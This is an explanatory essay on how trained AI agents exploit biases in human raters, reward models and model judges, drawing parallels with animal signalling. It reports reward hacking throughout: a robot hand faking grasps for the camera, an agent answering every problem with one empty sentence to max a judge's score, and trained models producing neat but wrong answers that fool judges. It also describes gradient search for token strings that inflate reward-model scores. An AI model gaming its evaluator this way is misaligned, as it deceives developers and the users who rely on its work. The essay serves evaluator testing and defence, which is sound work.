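# Can human and model evaluators resist agents that exploit their perceptual biases?

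## Evaluators, trained agents and animal signals

An evaluator is a person or model whose verdicts on an AI agent's outputs steer that agent's training. Developers rely on evaluators for tasks where nobody can write a formula for success, such as writing a helpful summary or a polite reply. But the agent gains from anything that improves the verdict, even if the work itself is no better. If the evaluator has a consistent blind spot, training can fit the agent's outputs to it.

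OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example, in which a simulated robot hand was trained to grasp an object. People watched short videos of the hand and judged which attempts looked better. The agent learned to move the hand into the camera's line of sight to the object, which looked like a grasp on video although the hand held nothing. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could estimate depth.

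The agent needed no notion of a camera or a viewer to learn this behavior. It started with random movements. Presumably some happened to look like a grasp from the camera's position, people approved of those, and training made them more frequent.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, includes the hand alongside cases where the reward was a formula. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for instance, an agent circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly. It never finished the race but scored about 20 percent more than human players. Having a person judge the agent is a natural remedy, because anyone watching would see that it was not racing. But the reward then depends on human perception, including its errors, as the hand shows.

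### How training on verdicts works

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, describes the method behind these experiments. It uses two neural networks. The agent, also called the policy, takes in an observation and outputs an action. The reward model learns from human comparisons to predict what people would prefer, and scores each of the agent's actions.

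Three processes run at the same time. Reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error, making actions more likely when the reward model scores them highly. The software picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and a person says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. The reward model learns from all the comparisons collected so far, and the agent trains on its updated scores.

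To turn choices into scores, the method assumes that a person's chance of preferring a clip depends on the total reward the model gives it. If clip A has total a and clip B has total b, then

P(person prefers A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

Equal totals give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 for clip A gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the totals so that the probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. To correct for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time, so the predicted probability never goes above 0.95.

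That correction handles the random errors of a careless evaluator, which average out over many comparisons, but not those of a fooled evaluator. Someone misled by the camera angle makes the same mistake each time, and the reward model learns the mistake as if it were a preference.

Using a reward model reduces the amount of human feedback needed to train an agent. The same method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make, while the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of what the agent did. For the rest, the agent learned from the reward model's predictions of what a person would have said.

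Language models are trained in much the same way. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps: collecting human feedback on a model's outputs, fitting a reward model to that feedback, and optimising the language model against the reward model. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the outputs drift from those of the original model.

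Another language model can replace the human annotators. This model judge scores an output, or accepts or rejects it. A judge that is given no correct answer for comparison is called "reference-free", and it has to rely on the output and what it learned in training. For mathematics and code, developers can instead use automatic checks such as unit tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that all of these evaluators share one flaw, because each is a simplified stand-in for what the developers want. A unit test is in a sense more objective than a human rater, but it checks only what its author thought to test.

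Wang and colleagues describe the problem as a gap between the true value of an output and the reward it earns. Training uses only the reward. Because a score is much simpler than the work it measures, very different outputs can receive the same score. A weak judge may give full marks to both a valid proof and a fabricated argument. The training signal then doesn't favour the proof, and if the fabrication is easier to produce, the agent will tend to fabricate.

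For a judge that accepts or rejects answers, the judge–truth gap is the share of answers it accepts minus the share that are correct. If it accepts 80 out of 100 answers when 60 are correct, the gap is 20 percentage points. The agent's reward reflects how many answers the judge accepts, not how many are correct, so someone with independent access to the correct answers has to measure the gap.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between evaluators who lack information and evaluators who have all the information they need but still judge badly. They regard the first problem as tractable. The robot hand is an example of it, since the missing information was depth, which the white lines supplied. The second problem can occur when a reader sees the whole of a wrong answer and may still approve of it because it sounds confident. They count this among the fundamental limits of training on human feedback,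 because the reward model learns what people approve of, and an agent can exploit any difference between that and what is good. The hand is therefore a slightly misleading example of the wider problem, because it was so easy to fix.

### Senders, receivers and the biases between them

Biologists distinguish signals from cues. *Signaling* (Smaldino, 2024) defines a signal as an act by which a sender communicates information to influence a receiver's behaviour. A cue also informs others, but it did not evolve for that purpose. *Animal signals* (Laidre and Johnstone) gives the example of a mouse that rustles in the undergrowth as it feeds. The rustling reveals the mouse's location to a predator, but is purely a by-product of feeding.

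Cues can turn into signals. Many threat displays seem to have begun as the first movements of a real attack. Rivals could read these movements, and selection then exaggerated them. Something similar can happen to the length of an answer. People who work harder on a question often write more about it, so length starts out as a cue to effort. Once a reward model has learned that association, training rewards length directly, and length no longer indicates much about effort. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target.

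A signal can also evolve to fit a response that the receiver already had for other reasons, which is called sensory exploitation. *The Role of Sexual Selection in the Evolution of Chemical Signals* describes a possible case in the European beewolf, a wasp that hunts honeybees. Females find their prey partly by smelling a compound in the honeybee's alarm pheromone. Males produce the same compound and may attract mates by exploiting the females' response to the smell of food.

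*Do carnivorous plants exploit prey perceptual bias?* defines a perceptual bias as a disproportionate response to a particular class of stimuli, and points out that a sender who exploits one, unlike a mimic, needs no original to copy. By the same logic, an output could win over a judge without resembling any good answer the judge has seen, and someone who looks only for convincing imitations of good answers would miss it.

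In the same literature, a supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated version of a natural stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one. Brood parasitism, best known in cuckoos, is laying eggs in another bird's nest and leaving the host to raise the chicks. Honest signalling is a state in which signals are accurate, at least on average, and neither sender nor receiver would gain by behaving differently.

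Biologists use "bias" broadly. According to *Endless forms of sexual selection*, a receiver's biases may be sensory, perceptual or cognitive, and may be inherited or learned. "Perceptual bias" is equally broad here and covers any systematic error in how an evaluator assesses an output, from misjudging depth in a video to preferring long answers.

Exploiting a bias doesn't always hurt the receiver. The biologist Michael Ryan and Molly Cummings reviewed hundreds of cases in which male traits exploit hidden preferences in females. In Nautilus' *The Mate Selection Trapdoor*, Ryan gives the example of fiddler crabs. Males build towers beside their burrows, and females' eyes are especially sensitive to objects that stick up from the ground. The towers attract a female's attention and lead her to shelter from predators. Clear headings in a written answer may work similarly, since they please the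 judge and also help the reader. An evaluator's preference for a feature therefore doesn't prove harm, which arises when the agent can supply the feature without the quality that used to go with it.

### Manipulation and sales resistance

The argument among biologists goes back to a 1978 chapter by Richard Dawkins and John Krebs. In their reading, earlier students of animal behaviour had treated communication as cooperation, in which the sender informs and the receiver benefits. They objected that natural selection favours whatever helps the individual that does it, so senders should evolve to make receivers do what suits the sender. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, quote Dawkins and Krebs's conclusion: "If information is shared at all it is likely to be false information".

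The game theorist John Maynard Smith worked out how bluffing can make threats unreliable. Suppose a certain display reliably predicts an attack in some population. A mutant that gives the display without being ready to fight will drive rivals off at little risk, so its descendants will spread until every animal gives the display and it no longer predicts an attack.

The biological definitions of "manipulate" and "deceive" don't require a mind, although the words suggest one. Searcy and Nowicki call a signal deceptive when its usual meaning is false in a particular case, and the receiver responds in a way that benefits the sender and would benefit the receiver if that meaning were true. The robot hand meets this definition. The viewer saw a hand over an object and approved, which would have been correct for a real grasp, but there was no grasp, and the approval raised the agent's reward. Developers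 can apply the definition without knowing what the agent intended, which is useful because they need to detect such outputs well before anyone settles that question.

Searcy and Nowicki also point out that the 1978 argument fails to explain why receivers respond at all. If a signal brings receivers no benefit on average, selection should favour those that ignore it. Senders would then gain nothing by signalling, and signalling should disappear, yet animals signal constantly.

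*Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?* (Beecher, 2021) also objects that the original theory gave receivers no agency, when they ought to evolve "sales resistance" to propaganda. Receivers can even make demands of signalers. In many species, a female will not mate with a silent male, although calling puts him in danger. Male túngara frogs add "chucks" to their call because the chucks attract females, even though they also attract frog-eating bats.

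In a second chapter, *Animal signals*, Krebs and Dawkins (1984) added the receiver as a "mind-reader" that tries to predict what the sender will do. They noted that when an animal tunes its senses to read another, it gives the animal being read "a key" to its nervous system. Evaluators have a similar problem, because an agent can learn to produce each feature they use to recognise good work.

Beecher now thinks the two views describe one process, an arms race between manipulation and resistance that may settle into mostly honest signalling. Receivers can still rely on signals that are only mostly honest. Hurd (2010), in *Honest Signaling*, compares this to a city where 5 percent of 20-dollar bills are counterfeit. People still accept the bills but treat each one as worth 19 dollars.

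Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) doubt that the race reaches equilibrium so readily. They object that game-theoretic models severely restrict the number of possible strategies and assume that players know everything about their environment. Under more realistic assumptions, they argue, the equilibrium disappears and exploitative strategies dominate, so evolution may be out of equilibrium much of the time. This objection seems especially relevant to language models, because no one could list all their possible outputs. In any case, that equilibrium depends on receivers changing when senders cheat them, and an evaluator may not change.

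### From animals to training, and where the comparison fails

In the analogy with animal signalling, the agent is the sender, the evaluator is the receiver, the output is the signal and training updates act as selection. Training involves no genes, but Smaldino notes that signalling can evolve without them, because individual learning and social transmission also select some behaviours over others.

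Two expectations about animal signals apply fairly well to trained agents. Agents should first exploit biases that the evaluator already has, because those earn reward from the start. Exploitation should also depend on how far the interests of agent and evaluator overlap. When doing the work is the easiest way to get a good verdict, their interests conflict little, and Beecher's account would predict reliable signals. Problems arise when it is easier to look good than to do the work, as when blocking a camera takes much less motor skill than closing a set of fingers around an object.

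Among animals, selection acts on both parties, but a judge that stays frozen during a training run cannot develop resistance. Searcy and Nowicki objected to Dawkins and Krebs that cheated receivers stop responding. That objection does not apply to a frozen judge, which will score the next output by the same rule even if it has accepted a thousand bad ones. So the 1978 theory, though incomplete as an account of animals, describes a frozen judge quite closely. In Hurd's banknote example, a bill is worth 19 dollars only as long as counterfeits stay at 5 percent, and training against a fixed judge rewards the agent for producing the equivalent of more counterfeits.

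Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they gathered all their comparisons at the beginning of training. On the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. They concluded that human feedback has to continue while the agent learns. Continued feedback is not enough by itself, though. In the case of the hand, it helped to change what the evaluators could see. OpenAI's method already collected new comparisons during training, but more comparisons from people who could not see depth would only have reinforced the hand's behavior.

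Animhosts and evaluators also differ in what happens to them when they are fooled. A small bird that raises a cuckoo chick usually loses its own brood, and over generations such losses favour hosts that are harder to fool. When a model judge accepts a wrong answer, the error harms the developer or whoever later relies on the agent. The judge is affected only if somebody measures the error and retrains or replaces it. Human raters have somewhat more at stake, but their incentives can be poor too. Casper and colleagues observe that many of them earn a fixed amount per example, which encourages them to cut corners.

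Gradient training also searches much faster than mutation. A mutation alters a genome in no particular direction, and its effect on survival takes at least a generation to show. In reinforcement learning, each batch of attempts is scored, and the agent's parameters are then shifted towards whatever scored well. A single run could find a bias that a population of animals might take thousands of generations to find. The penalty for drifting away from the original model has no obvious counterpart in nature. It limits how far the agent moves from that model for a given gain in reward, but it does not make the judge better at telling a good output from a bad one.

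A language model may also know something about its evaluator before it is trained with that evaluator. Its earlier training data probably included grading guides, complaints about graders, and research on the biases of model judges, so it could guess what will please an evaluator, whereas the cuckoo's ancestors had to find their hosts' weaknesses by trial and error. Wang and colleagues report evidence that training on apparently harmless shortcuts can teach a more general strategy, in which the model treats the evaluator as an object separate from the task. The robot hand had no such knowledge or strategy to draw on, and it still found the one place in the scene where it appeared to succeed while doing nothing.

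## Finding the biases an evaluator already has

Training an agent against an evaluator amounts to a long search for the evaluator's biases. A developer can look for these biases first by showing the evaluator a wide range of inputs and recording its responses. Biologists have tested animals this way for about seventy years, and their experience suggests including inputs the animal would never meet in nature.

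Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, used dummies to test what animals respond to. A herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, which prompts the parent to regurgitate food. Tinbergen offered chicks various models and counted their pecks. A red knitting needle with three white bands drew more pecks than an accurate model of a gull's head. Small songbirds that lay pale, speckled eggs likewise preferred to sit on a bright blue dummy egg with black spots, even though it was so large that they kept sliding off.

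Someone who had tested chicks only with realistic heads would never have found their response to the needle.

*Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, a study of a cichlid fish that lives in empty snail shells, suggests that a test for biases should go far outside the normal range. The researchers printed replica shells with features up to three standard deviations above the population mean. The most common preference was open-ended, meaning it was still rising at the most extreme shell, so even that range was too narrow to show where the preference stops.

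*Endless forms of sexual selection* describes two other patterns. In a peak shift, the animal responds most strongly to a stimulus more extreme than the one it learned to favour. In an area shift, the animal still responds most strongly to the favoured stimulus, but it responds more to deviations in one direction than in the other. A developer can plot the same kind of response curve for a judge by lengthening an answer in stages, without adding content, and having the judge score each version.

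The shape of the response curve depends partly on what the experimenter changes about the stimulus. *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed experiments on animals from insects to humans. Responses often kept rising as a stimulus became more intense, but they peaked close to the familiar stimulus when the change only rearranged the same amount of stimulation. Length, headings and praise seem more like intensity, since an agent can always supply more of them. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason to test evaluators with answers much longer or more flattering than any normal one.

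### Isolating what the receiver responds to

Detecting a preference is easier than identifying which feature it responds to. The túngara frog's basic call is a whine of about 300 milliseconds, to which the male can add one to seven chucks of about 30 milliseconds each, according to *Development of Communication Behaviour*. *Cadences of the collective* notes that females find calls with chucks five times as attractive as whines alone. Most of a chuck's energy lies above 1500 hertz, but *Neural Activity Patterns in Response to Interspecific and Intraspecific Variation* reports that an artificial chuck with only low frequencies can produce the same preference. Some researchers have therefore proposed that females respond to the total sound energy in the call. The mechanism remains uncertain, because the study found no matching difference in the eleven brain regions it examined.

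The same confusion can arise with a judge. If adding headings raises a score, the cause could be the headings or the extra words. Replacing each heading with a plain sentence of the same length would help separate the two.

Whether a test finds a bias can also depend on the setting and the task. In one earlier experiment, the proportion of chucks explained 84 percent of the variation in female frogs' preference between two calling males. But *Variation in sexual signals and defensive strategies elicits receiver-dependent shifts in attractiveness* found no direct effect of chucks in an experiment that included more of the natural setting, such as the midges that bite calling frogs. *Humans are not fooled by size illusions in attractiveness judgements* reports that whether people see a size illusion depends on what the experimenter asks them to judge. A model judge may likewise show no bias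 when it scores one answer at a time but show one when it compares two, so a developer should test it with the prompt, scoring scale and kind of task that it will have in training.

Developers also cannot assume that a bias in one judge will appear in another. Cuckoo chicks' begging calls are a standard example of a supernormal stimulus because they lead some host parents to bring extra food. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that when researchers played the calls to barn swallows, an uncommon host, the males fed their chicks less often.

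### Did the preference come first?

If an agent's answers grow longer during training and the judge likes long answers, it is tempting to conclude that the judge's bias caused the change. Biologists face a similar problem when males have an ornament that females prefer, since the ornament and the preference might have evolved together. Alexandra Basolo, who studied the long "swords" on the tails of male swordtail fish, proposed four criteria for showing that a trait evolved to fit an existing bias:

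- The species has the trait and a preference for it, and uses the trait in choosing mates.
- The trait was absent, or present only in a primitive form, in the species' ancestors.
- The ancestors already had the preference.
- A bias in the senses or brain accurately and specifically predicts the direction of the preference.

Biologists can't test extinct ancestors, so they test living relatives and infer what the ancestors preferred. The túngara frog's relatives provide some evidence, since most species in its genus have calls without chucks, yet females in several of those species prefer calls with chucks.

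Mizuno and Soma (2023), in *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches*, applied the method to a family of birds in which about a quarter of the 134 species have white dots in their plumage. The family's common ancestor probably had none. Mizuno and Soma showed white dots and stripes to 95 birds from 12 species and counted how often each bird looked at each pattern. Hungry birds directed about 61.5 percent of their looks at the dots (95 percent confidence interval 50.7 to 70.3). After feeding, the figure was 56.1 percent, which was not clearly different from chance. Species with and without dots showed similar preferences.

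The evidence is suggestive but not strong. Mizuno and Soma estimate a 62 percent probability that the common ancestor had the hunger-related preference, and their data for some species came from just one or two birds.

Developers have a much easier job, because they can save copies of the judge and agent before training and test them directly. They can check whether the judge already favoured long answers and whether the agent's answers were short at the start. To meet Basolo's last criterion, they should also write down in advance which features of the agent's answers they expect to increase. If the agent exploits something else, their tests missed a bias.

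The language model from which the judge was made is also worth testing. If that model already prefers flattering answers, the preference probably didn't come from the human comparisons used to adapt the model, and collecting cleaner comparisons may not remove it.

### Why any trained recogniser has biases

Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002), in *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*, show why a recogniser cannot avoid bias by storing the right response to every possible input. An eye with 1000 receptors, each either on or off, has 2^1000 possible patterns of stimulation, which is too many for any brain or genome to store. A real recogniser has far fewer parameters, and each of them affects the response to many inputs. Learning to respond to one input therefore changes the responses to others, including some the recogniser has never encountered.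 Biologists call the resulting biases hidden preferences.

Extra capacity does not necessarily help a network resist manipulation. In their simulations, networks with more receptors were easier to manipulate on average. More receptors let a network tell more inputs apart, but this also increases the number of inputs it can respond to badly.

Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak demonstrated hidden preferences in 1993 with a very small neural network. *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology* (Kamo, 2000) describes its design. It had an artificial retina of 6 by 6 cells, a hidden layer of 10 cells and a single output cell that accepted or rejected each image. The birds were crude figures made of black squares. The target bird had a tail two squares long, and a bird of the wrong species had a tail one square long. Enquist and Arak trained the network to accept the target wherever it appeared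 on the retina, and to reject the short-tailed bird and various random patterns. After training, they showed the network new birds, and it responded more strongly to birds with longer tails than to the target.

In Kamo's version, each cell fires with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−a(Σ wᵢxᵢ − h))),

where the xᵢ are the cell's inputs, the wᵢ are the weights that training adjusts, h is a threshold and a sets how sharply the cell responds. The same weights process every image, so training cannot adjust the response to one tail length and leave all the others alone.

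The psychologist Kenneth Spence had suggested in 1937 how learning to tell two things apart could shift a preference. Suppose that the network's attraction to the target spreads to similar tail lengths in a bell-shaped curve, and its aversion to the short tail spreads in the same way. The response to tail length x is then

r(x) = exp(−(x − 2)² / 2s²) − exp(−(x − 1)² / 2s²),

where s is the width of each curve. At a tail length of 2 the attraction has reached its maximum, so a slightly longer tail costs almost nothing. The aversion is still fading, however, so the total response continues to rise. With s = 1, it peaks at a tail length of about 2.54. With s = 0.4 the two curves hardly overlap, and the peak is at about 2.04, which an experimenter could easily miss.

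Reward models also learn from contrasts between preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answers in the training data tend to be a little longer, then on this account the model should favour answers even longer than those.

But the 1993 result is doubtful. Kamo and two colleagues trained 20 networks with the same architecture for 10,000 generations. In each generation, each network was shown 150 images, gaining a point for accepting the target and losing one for accepting anything else. The ten best networks were then copied twice each, with random mutations. By the end, the networks accepted the target 98.1 percent of the time and the short-tailed bird 2.6 percent of the time. They also often accepted a bird with a three-square tail, but less often than the target. Kamo suspects that Enquist and Arak may have stopped training too early. If longer training narrows the curves in Spence's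 account, that could explain why the shift disappeared.

The choice of examples to reject made a large difference. Kamo normally trained the networks to reject the same 20 random patterns throughout. When the patterns changed every generation, the networks learned much less well and still accepted about 60 percent of random patterns at the end of training. Reward models may have a similar weakness, because people usually compare two serious attempts at a task and rarely have to reject a meaningless one.

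Kamo still defended the broader idea, arguing with Ghirlanda and Enquist in *The evolution of signal form* (2003) that biases in recognition can drive the evolution of exaggerated and costly signals.

Another early result depended on the test conditions. Enquist and Arak reported in 1994 that networks trained to recognise patterns from several angles favoured symmetrical ones. Bullock and Cliff (1996), in *Modelling Biases and Biasing Models*, got the same result when they rotated the patterns in steps of 90 degrees. When they used steps of 22.5 degrees, which is closer to how real objects turn, the patterns that did best were more uniform, with bold colours. They concluded that the networks actually preferred uniformity, and that the coarse rotations had made this look like a preference for symmetry. A judge's apparent preference for bullet points could likewise be a preference for short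 lines.

Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected in 1995 that these networks were too simple to reveal general principles of perception. Real animals might solve the same problems quite differently, and the networks' response to exaggerated signals might not closely parallel supernormal responses in animals. Basolo and other biologists defended the models, arguing that their simplicity was a strength. If even a tiny network can come to prefer things it has never encountered, they reasoned, a system with more dimensions and more complex connections should have more such preferences.

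Kamo's failed replication weakens that defence by casting doubt on the simplest case, but the evidence from animals does not depend on that case. Ghirlanda and Enquist found similar response patterns across many species, whether the response was learned or inherited, and saw no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal responses. Dawkins and Guilford's objection also applies less to reward models, because they are neural networks. Still, developers cannot predict a language model's biases from a 36-cell retina, so they have to test for them.

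### Where a bias can enter

A list of features to test will reflect the biases its writer has already thought of. Biologists divide communication into stages, which offer a more systematic starting point. Seven of these stages come after the signal reaches the receiver, and each can introduce its own bias. The questions in the right-hand column apply these seven stages to evaluators.

| Stage | In an animal | Question to ask about an evaluator |
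|---|---|---|
| Reception | Sense organs pick up the signal against background noise | Does a camera angle or a length limit hide something important? |
| Transduction | Receptors convert the signal into nerve activity | Does shrinking an image or splitting text into tokens lose details? |
| Coding | The sense organ does some initial processing | Do unusual characters or spacing change the score? |
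| Perception | The brain registers the signal | Does an error count for less in the middle of a long answer? |
| Classification | The brain sorts the signal into a category | Does anything laid out like a proof pass for a proof? |
| Assessment | The animal extracts information about the sender | Does confident wording raise the score of a wrong answer? |
| Decision | The animal chooses a response | Does the rule for combining judgements favour certain answers? |

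The match is loose, especially in the middle rows, because a language model has no clear boundary between perceiving an answer and classifying it. The list still helps in choosing a remedy. In the robot-hand experiment, for example, the white lines worked because the problem was at reception.

### Pairs of answers that differ in one feature

The most direct test of a reward model or model judge uses pairs of answers. A developer takes a set of answers, some correct and some wrong, and makes edited copies that each change a single feature. Useful edits include doubling the length without adding content, adding headings, replacing "probably" with "certainly", and opening with praise for the question. For a judge that gives scores, the quantity to record is

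ΔR = R(edited answer) − R(original answer).

When a judge compares two answers, bias can be measured by the share of pairs in which the edited copy wins. Each pair should appear in both orders, in case the judge favours whichever answer comes first. If the feature has no effect, the edited copy should win about half the time.

Results for wrong answers are worth examining separately. An evaluator's slight preference for confident language may be harmless when the answers are right, but if it pushes wrong answers past the acceptance threshold, it raises the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts. It also helps to look at the full distribution of score changes, because an average near zero can hide large increases for a few answers.

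The test needs a second set of edits that *should* lower the score. Otherwise, a judge that gave every answer the same mark would appear unbiased.

Earlier work had found that reward models for whole answers favour length and that models trained on feedback tend to agree with users. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) tests whether process reward models, which score each step of a piece of reasoning instead of or in addition to its final answer, are harder to fool. It uses both kinds of edit.

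They tested two models with 7 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM. Qwen's model looks for the first mistake, so they took the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution. Skywork's estimates the chance of eventual success, so they took the score at the last step. OpenAI's GPT-4o made thousands of edits to existing solutions to maths problems and checked them, and the researchers inspected pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5. These are the average changes on a scale from 0 to 1:

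| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| *Edits that keep the meaning* | | |
| Rephrase | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| *Edits that break the reasoning or its link to the question* | | |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unsupported assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
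| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes of wording hardly affected the models' scores, which is somewhat reassuring, but the models responded much less consistently to errors. Adding an unsupported assumption to a solution lowered Skywork's score by only 0.15 on average, although some of those assumptions may have been harmless and deserved only a small drop. Removing the question barely changed Qwen's score. That is defensible for a model that checks for wrong steps, but it means that a valid solution to a different problem might score well.

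The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the models handled unrelated questions. Its main text says Skywork reliably penalises them, with a typical drop of about 0.8, and Qwen mostly misses them. The appendix averages shown above suggest the opposite. It would be unwise to choose between the models based on that test.

### Meaningless inputs and gradient search

A judge should reject some inputs whatever the question is, such as an empty answer, a single punctuation mark, a copy of the question, or an introduction with no solution after it. These inputs make testing easy because nobody has to work out the correct answers. Each acceptance is an error that an agent can exploit without doing any work. A developer should try each input on many questions, including some that are too hard for the judge, since a judge that cannot solve a problem may rely more on how an answer looks.

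People will think of only some of these inputs. If the developer has access to the judge's weights, a program can search for others. It adds a string of tokens to some wrong answers, calculates how small changes to the string would affect the score, moves the string in the direction that raises it and repeats. Tiwari and colleagues searched for the string e that maximised

average R(q, τ + e) − λΩ(e),

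where q is a question, τ is a flawed solution and τ + e is that solution with the string added. The program begins with a blend of possible tokens at each position. The penalty Ω measures how blended they still are, and raising its weight λ gradually forces the program to settle on actual tokens.

They ran the search on eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and tested the resulting strings on eight from 2025. A smaller Skywork model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave the 2025 solutions an average score of 0.305. A string of 100 tokens raised that average to 0.924, although the reasoning was as flawed as before. The strings were mostly formatting tokens and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus".

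One string exploited a general weakness, since it worked on problems it was not designed for. Strings close to it also scored well, so an agent could benefit without finding the exact sequence.

The 7-billion-parameter Skywork model was more resistant. Its score on the 2025 solutions rose from 0.320 to at most 0.389. Qwen's score fell from 0.287 to 0.245 with a 100-token string. Differences this small mean little with only eight solutions in each set, but neither model was nearly as vulnerable as the smaller one.

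### A short training run

The most realistic way to find a judge's biases is to train a small agent briefly with the judge's score as its only reward, and check its answers against the correct ones. Tiwari and colleagues did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and the 2024 AIME problems. When the small Skywork model was the judge, the score climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded about 4 percent.

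To find out what the agent had learned, they rephrased its solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The untrained agent averaged 0.246 on these problems and the trained agent 0.641. Rephrasing cut the trained agent's score to 0.472, so 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 percent, depended on wording. They attribute the rest to content, but that isn't good evidence of better reasoning, because so few answers were correct in training.

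Qwen's model, which had resisted the gradient search, did even worse. Within the first 100 training steps, the agent's score reached a perfect 1.0 and its accuracy fell to zero. The agent had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Qwen's score depends on the worst step, and a response with no mathematics in it has no wrong step. Of the stages above, this bias entered at the decision, because the scoring rule did not measure whether the agent had made progress. A developer could have found the problem before training the agent by trying a few empty introductions on the model.

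### What a clean result does not show

Qwen's results are a good reason not to rely on a single kind of test. The gradient search could only add tokens to a flawed solution, whereas the agent was free to leave the solution out. A search that finds nothing may also have missed a bias that exists. On the solutions used for the search, Qwen's score started at 0.658, and the best 100-token string lowered it to 0.437, which is worse than adding nothing. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the lowest-step rule blocked the attack because raising the score of one step lowered the scores of others. That may be right, but it would only explain why this attack failed, and other attacks might still succeed.

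Pairs of ordinary answers have a similar limitation. Rephrasing existing solutions hardly changed the larger Skywork model's scores, but rephrasing an agent's answers removed much of the increase in score it had gained from the smaller model. The difference in model size may explain some of this. Another likely reason is that training had made the agent's answers different from the existing solutions, and their scores depended more on wording.

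A clean training run is better evidence, but only for one agent and one length of training. A stronger agent might find a trick that a small one missed. The opposite error is also possible, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model can solve very few AIME problems and so had little to gain from honest attempts. An agent that could do the mathematics might have behaved better with the same judge.

Finally, the number of tests limits which error rates they can rule out. A judge that rejects all of 300 meaningless inputs could still accept up to about 1 percent of such inputs, at the 95 percent confidence level. An agent that produced 200,000 of them during training could then get about 2,000 approved, and each approval would make similar outputs more likely.

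## Predicting how far training will exploit a model judge

A bias can go unexploited for a long time, as the preference for chucks did among the túngara frog's relatives. A model judge may likewise have a weakness that a particular agent never finds, or gains little from finding. To predict how far training will exploit a judge's errors, a developer also needs to know about the agent, starting with how often it is right.

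### The gap and its ceiling

The judge–truth gap depends on the agent's accuracy and on both of the judge's error rates. Let a be the agent's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate, and m its false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers it rejects. Out of all the agent's answers, the judge accepts a(1 − m) that are correct and (1 − a)f that are wrong. Subtracting the accuracy from the total share accepted gives

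gap = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f − a = (1 − a)f − am.

Since f cannot exceed 1 and m cannot be negative, the gap is at most 1 − a. In other words, a judge cannot wrongly accept more answers than the agent gets wrong.

Suppose a judge rejects 10 percent of correct answers, and training raises its false-positive rate from 0.2 to 0.6:

| Agent's accuracy | Gap before | Gap after | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
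| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.8 |

The same change in the judge's error rate adds twice as much to the gap at the lower accuracy. The gap of 0.02 is also a little misleading, because that judge accepts a fifth of all wrong answers and its mistaken rejections of correct answers almost cancel these out. Both error rates are therefore worth recording along with the gap.

### What training does to the wrong answers

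The gap can come close to its ceiling in practice. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on its own verdicts. In each round, the model answered 128 grade-school maths questions four times each, then judged its answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and made the accepted ones more likely using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

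Zhou measured accuracy by comparing each final answer with the correct one. The result never appeared in a prompt or affected the reward, so training could not fit the model to it. On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. The final gap between the two was about 0.74, and the ceiling was 0.79.

Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the model's reasoning and asking only for a final answer and a short trace. In a single run on related problems where the model could reason at length, accuracy before training was 0.84 and the gap after training was only 0.09. The judge still accepted 54 percent of the wrong answers, but there were far fewer of them. Developers rarely turn off reasoning, but they do train agents on problems near the limit of the agents' ability, where accuracy is also low.

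A control run supports the view that the judge's verdicts caused the inflation. Zhou kept the same questions and training method but rewarded answers that matched the correct one. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the gap changed by less than 0.01.

In the main experiment, the number of wrong answers hardly changed, but they became more convincing. The original judge accepted 65 percent of them before training and about 91 percent afterwards. Length does not explain the increase, because the wrong answers it accepted became shorter on average. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes. They also fooled judges that were not used in training. The false-positive rate rose from 0.48 to 0.57 for a Llama judge and from 0.76 to 0.92 for a Gemma judge. Testing the original judge only for a preference for long answers would not have predicted these results. Making the judge commit to its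 own answer first removed most of the effect.

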